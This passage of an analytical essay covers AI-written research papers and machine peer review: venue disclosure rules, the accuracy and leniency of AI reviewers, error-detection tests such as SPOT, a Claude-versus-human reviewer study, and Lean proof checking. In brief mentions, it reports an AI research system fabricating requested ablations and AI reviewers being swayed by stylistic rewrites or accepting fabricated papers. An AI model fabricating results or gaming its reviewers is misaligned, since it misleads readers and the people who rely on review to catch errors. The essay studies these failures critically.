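The journal's ordinary checks kept both papers from taking up reviewers' time. But they stopped the FARS paper because of its sources and presentation, and nobody has independently verified its results. A version with the same experiments but tidier figures and more published sources might have reached reviewers. Heavy use of preprints would also be a poor reason to reject a machine learning paper, since researchers in the field routinely cite them. Mahoney knew about the trial in advance, so she may have looked at the figures more closely than an editor normally would.

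### What venues now require

*IEEE Access* requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, images and code in the acknowledgements, and to say which system they used, where they used it and how much. It only recommends disclosure for language editing. The trial showed how easily authors can evade such a rule. The FARS manuscript came with a statement that an automated research system had produced it, but Skuse deleted the statement and put his own name on the paper.

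机器之心 describes several other measures from 2026:

| Venue | Measure |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view | People must do most of the writing; AI may only help with tasks such as polishing the language |
| arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning | A one-year ban for every author of a paper with clear evidence that nobody checked a language model's output; after that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will post them |
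| TMLR | Yearly limits on submissions per author; an AI-written review of each paper's soundness alongside the human reviews; a requirement to communicate the findings clearly |

NeurIPS used the AI detector Pangram to examine the 971 submissions to its position-paper track and found that 273, or 28%, got the highest possible AI score. But the results depended heavily on the software's settings. The share of papers scoring between 90% and 100% fell from 42.7% to 12.7% when NeurIPS analysed the text in medium-sized segments. Such a large change would make a rule against AI writing hard to enforce fairly.

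The arXiv penalty has a firmer basis because it applies to invented references or chatbot remarks left in the text. Authors who remove these traces avoid it, even if their experiments are faulty.

TMLR introduced its limits after submissions tripled within a year and single-author submissions rose thirteenfold. A researcher can submit two single-author papers a year, or nine papers with nine authors each. Counting a nine-author paper as a ninth of a paper for each author would have allowed 18, and would have given people more reason to add authors who had done no work. The limits reduce the number of papers editors have to check, but they apply equally to good and bad research. TMLR also expects that papers written almost entirely by current AI systems will often fail its clarity requirement, though that may change as the systems' writing improves.

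The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected hundreds of submissions because their authors, who also had to serve as reviewers, broke a ban on using AI for reviews, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. These rejections were not based on whether AI had written the submissions.

Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a checklist like the one at Agents4Science, where authors report how much AI contributed to each stage of the research. This would give reviewers more information than a general statement that the authors used AI, but it still depends on authors answering truthfully. None of the measures in the table makes authors submit their code and logs, which Luo and colleagues want venues to require. Agents4Science did audit submitted code, but the report on submission 284 shows that the audits also need checking.

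## Whether machine checking catches what reviewers miss

Language models can read a paper in minutes, so they are an obvious way to make up for the shortage of volunteer reviewers. Lu and colleagues report in *Nature* that one such program, the Automated Reviewer, already performs about as well as human reviewers. It scores the papers that The AI Scientist writes.

### A lenient reviewer

The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It reads the PDF alongside the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. It does this five times per paper, then takes the role of an area chair and combines the five reviews into a meta-review with a final decision.

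Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's own for two sets of papers. The first set dated from 2017 to 2024, so the model's training data might have included ICLR's decisions on them. The second dated from 2025, after the training data ended. The human figures come from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and show how well one committee's decisions matched another's. In the table, a positive answer means "accept the paper".

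| | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

On the 2025 papers, the program's balanced accuracy equals the human figure, but the program tends to accept bad papers, while human reviewers tend to reject good ones. Suppose 30 of 100 papers deserve acceptance. The program would accept about 25 of them, along with 36 of the 70 that don't. The human committee would accept about 14 good papers and 12 bad ones. So 41% of the papers the program accepts would be good, compared with about 55% for the humans.

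"Deserve" here only means that the conference accepted the paper. Committees often disagree, so even a reviewer with perfect judgement would fall well short of a perfect score. The two rows also cover different papers from different conferences, so the comparison is inexact, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

They also report that the program significantly outperformed humans on the F1 score, but this advantage comes mostly from differences between the samples. ICLR had accepted 44% of the 2025 papers in the test, while NeurIPS accepted about a quarter, and a higher share of good papers raises the F1 score of any reviewer who accepts freely. Accepting every paper in the 2025 sample would give an F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the humans. If only a quarter of the papers had been good, the program would have scored about 0.49 with the same error rates, matching the humans.

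A lenient review program can still be useful. If a conference used it only to turn away weak papers before people read them, it would discard 39 of the 100 papers in the example, five of them good. But if it were the only check on a hundred AI-written papers before publication, it would let through about half of the bad ones. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues more generally that a proxy's value depends on what one wants to measure and which decisions follow from it.

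A conference could also make the program stricter by requiring a higher score, but this would turn away more good papers. When the program compares a random accepted paper with a random rejected one from the 2025 set, it ranks the accepted paper higher about 65% of the time. Changing the required score would not correct the pairs it ranks wrongly.

### Whether newer models write better papers

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist wrote with models from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. Scores rose with the models' release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation ($R^2 = 0.517$). The team concludes that paper quality consistently improves with newer models, and that the latest papers are close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

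Leniency alone would not produce this trend, because adding a point to every paper's score doesn't change the differences between models. The trend is misleading if newer models improve the parts of a paper the program can examine faster than the parts it can't. A better model writes clearer text and makes tidier figures, which can raise a paper's score even if the code has the same faults as before.

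Evidence suggests that presentation affects such scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) describes a study by Baumann and colleagues in which an automatic, mostly stylistic rewrite of 60 papers raised their scores from AI reviewers without any new experiments. In the Jr. AI Scientist trial, scores rose even when the software fabricated ablations that a reviewer had asked for.

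The trend shows only that newer models write papers that o4-mini rates more highly. Some of the improvement is probably real, since newer models run experiments with fewer crashes. To find out how much, people would have to audit the code behind papers from each generation of models, or at least review the papers without knowing which model wrote them.

Running five reviews helps less than it may seem to. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two scores for the same paper have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

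$$\frac{\sigma^2(1 + 4\rho)}{5}.$$

Averaging five reviews cuts the variance by 80% if their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), but by only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation for the Automated Reviewer is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues also found, across 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions, that AI reviewers agree with each other too much. Five copies of one model will tend to miss the same flaw, and a meta-review by that model can't recover what all five missed.

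### Finding errors that are known to exist

A more direct test of whether a model can find mistakes uses papers whose errors are already known. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced such a test, SPOT, in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. It contains 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction.

OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors, and most other models found almost none. No model had a precision above 6.1%, so at best about one objection in sixteen matched a known error. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again. The precision figures may be somewhat too low. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* acknowledges that the papers may contain real errors nobody has recorded, and the test counts an objection to one of those as false.

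Newer models do much better. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 29 errors in SPOT that concerned equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool, which is built on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

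The tool divides a paper into sections by theme and gives the harder ones more computing time. Separate agents then examine each section with the whole paper as context. A last agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to check that the papers and theorems the reports mention exist. This design is meant to avoid a problem with running a model many times. If each reading produces ten objections and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, ten readings leave a person with about 100 objections to sort through and still miss the critical error 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

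In one paper on Banach spaces, Gemini alone accepted a false claim about certain linear maps, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% overstates the progress, as Jayaram and colleagues partly acknowledge. The original test covered many fields, included duplicated figures, and required closer matches in wording, while the newer test gave credit for any logically equivalent description. The retractions are also public, so a recent model could have been trained on some of them. The newer test includes only 29 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for the tool's score runs from about 74% to 96%. It also counts errors found but not false objections, which were the original models' worst weakness.

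Google also gave an earlier version of the tool to people about to submit papers to STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, and to ICML. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said it found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% ran new experiments because of it. At STOC, where 124 authors answered, 11.6% reported such a gap. One of them, the computer scientist Vijay Vazirani, said it had found a "subtle though fatal bug" in his algorithm.

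But only 64.8% of the ICML respondents and 55.8% of those at STOC found the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors can dismiss a false objection quickly because they know their own paper, but an editor who used the feedback to reject papers would need an expert to check it. The tool also relied on outdated knowledge at first, as Claude Code did in its audit for Agents4Science.

A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models the same medical trial reports, containing planted errors, that the *BMJ* had sent to about 600 reviewers. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and the weakest model found more than half, while the human reviewers had found 27%.

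Some of these models' training data may have included accounts of the old experiment, but that can't explain the results on 58 trials published in 2026, where detection reached 99%. Nihar Shah considers the comparison with people somewhat unfair because a model keeps searching, and the reviewers weren't told to list every error. In a fairer test, both the models and the reviewers would be told to find every error, and objections to correct passages would also be counted.

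### Claude against paid reviewers

In October 2026, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University released a comparison that measures false statements. They run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to comment on colleagues' drafts before submission. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Claude review the same papers. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to judge which review in each pair was better. GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review overall in every pair. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs and chose Claude's review 87% of the time.

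The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) that the model was Claude Opus 4.8. One version had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, while another had a specially written prompt and searched the web about twelve times per paper. Searching helped most with suggesting missing literature, where Claude won 62% of comparisons without it and all of them with it.

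The judges read the reviews without rereading the papers. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave objects that they could therefore judge a review's form better than its scholarship. The objection is serious, because a confident, well-organised criticism of something the paper never said would look good to a judge who hadn't reread it. Musgrave also had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's own paper, and it criticised them for overstating their conclusions.

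King and Worthington had done two checks that answer part of the objection. They had Claude rewrite all the human reviews in its own style without changing the arguments, and the human reviews still won no comparisons, so tone alone doesn't explain the result. They also had a model compare individual statements in the reviews with the papers. A statement counted as false only if the paper directly contradicted it, for example if a review said the paper lacked a robustness test but its fifth section contained one.

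| | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8, without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Statements judged false | 152 of 956 (15.9%) | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one false statement | 64.2% | 37.1% |

People rechecked 90 of these judgements and agreed with 87. In the other three, the checking model had wrongly marked a statement by Claude as false. This is the most convincing part of the study, because it compares the reviews with the papers themselves and tests the most common worry about machine reviewers, that they make things up.

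The study doesn't show what share of the papers' errors either side found, because nobody knew which errors the 124 papers contained. A review can be accurate in every sentence and still miss the most important flaw. The reviewers' task was also to help authors improve a draft, not to decide whether to publish it. The study therefore supports using Claude to comment on manuscripts more than letting it decide which ones to accept.

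The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that 53.9% of survey responses rated the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, and that the AI misread some equations and tables. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that authors and committee members still rated the AI reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors.

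### Faults outside the manuscript

All of these tests concern errors in the manuscript. Luo and colleagues' auditor needed the logs and code to find faults outside it, and even models with access to the code can miss a lot. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested whether models could find places where a paper and its code disagree. Of 129 known discrepancies in 20 papers about language and vision, GPT-5 found 51.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41.1%. They rarely raised false alarms, and 88% of GPT-5's reports were correct. The true detection rates are probably lower, because many of the 129 discrepancies were listed only because one of the models had found them. Discrepancies missed by every model and every earlier check were not counted.

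These models are from 2025, and newer ones may have improved at finding discrepancies between a paper and its code as much as they have at reading proofs. But a proof is supposed to contain everything needed to check it, whereas finding a discrepancy can require comparing one sentence of the paper with one line among thousands in the code.

AI reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers, as Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *BadScientist*.

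### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has a much stronger kind of machine checking. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and proving them in full detail. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

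A favourable review does not give this guarantee. A language model that finds no error in a proof may have overlooked one, as even the Paper Assistant Tool did in three of 29 cases. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from the axioms it uses unless the kernel itself has a bug, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. A reader still has to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and leaves no gaps marked "to be proved later", but Lean can list both automatically.

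The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. Small conventions can make the two differ. In ordinary mathematics, no number $x$ satisfies $1/x = 0$. Lean's standard library defines division by zero to give zero, so the kernel will accept $x = 0$ as a solution. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $3 - 5 = 0$. A theorem can also have contradictory assumptions, such as a number that is both greater than five and less than three. Any conclusion follows from such assumptions, so a valid proof doesn't show that the conclusion is true.

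Such defects occur even in the problem sets that researchers use to test theorem-proving software. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checks for them. In ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, the checks raised 187 warnings about division by zero, and 142 remained after GPT-5.2 filtered out those it classified as harmless. Some of the 142 are probably false alarms, because GPT-5.2 classified only 83.3% of a small labelled sample of such warnings correctly. So although the kernel can check a proof without relying on fallible judgement, deciding whether the formal statement is the intended one still requires it.

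Comparing the Lean statement and its new definitions with the manuscript is much less work than checking a proof, though, because they may fit on a page while a proof may run to thousands of lines. If the comparison took a mathematician an hour, all 722 manuscripts would take about 18 working weeks, assuming every one had a Lean version. For those without one, an expert has to read the whole argument. For every manuscript, mathematicians also have to judge whether the theorem is new and whether anyone has a reason to care about it, because Lean can't check either.

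Machine learning papers have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, because their conclusions rest on experiments. Rerunning the code can confirm a number, but no program can verify that the number supports the conclusion. The "proof by example" in Opus 4.8's TabPFN paper would have failed in Lean, but in a machine learning paper only a reviewer's judgement could have stopped it.
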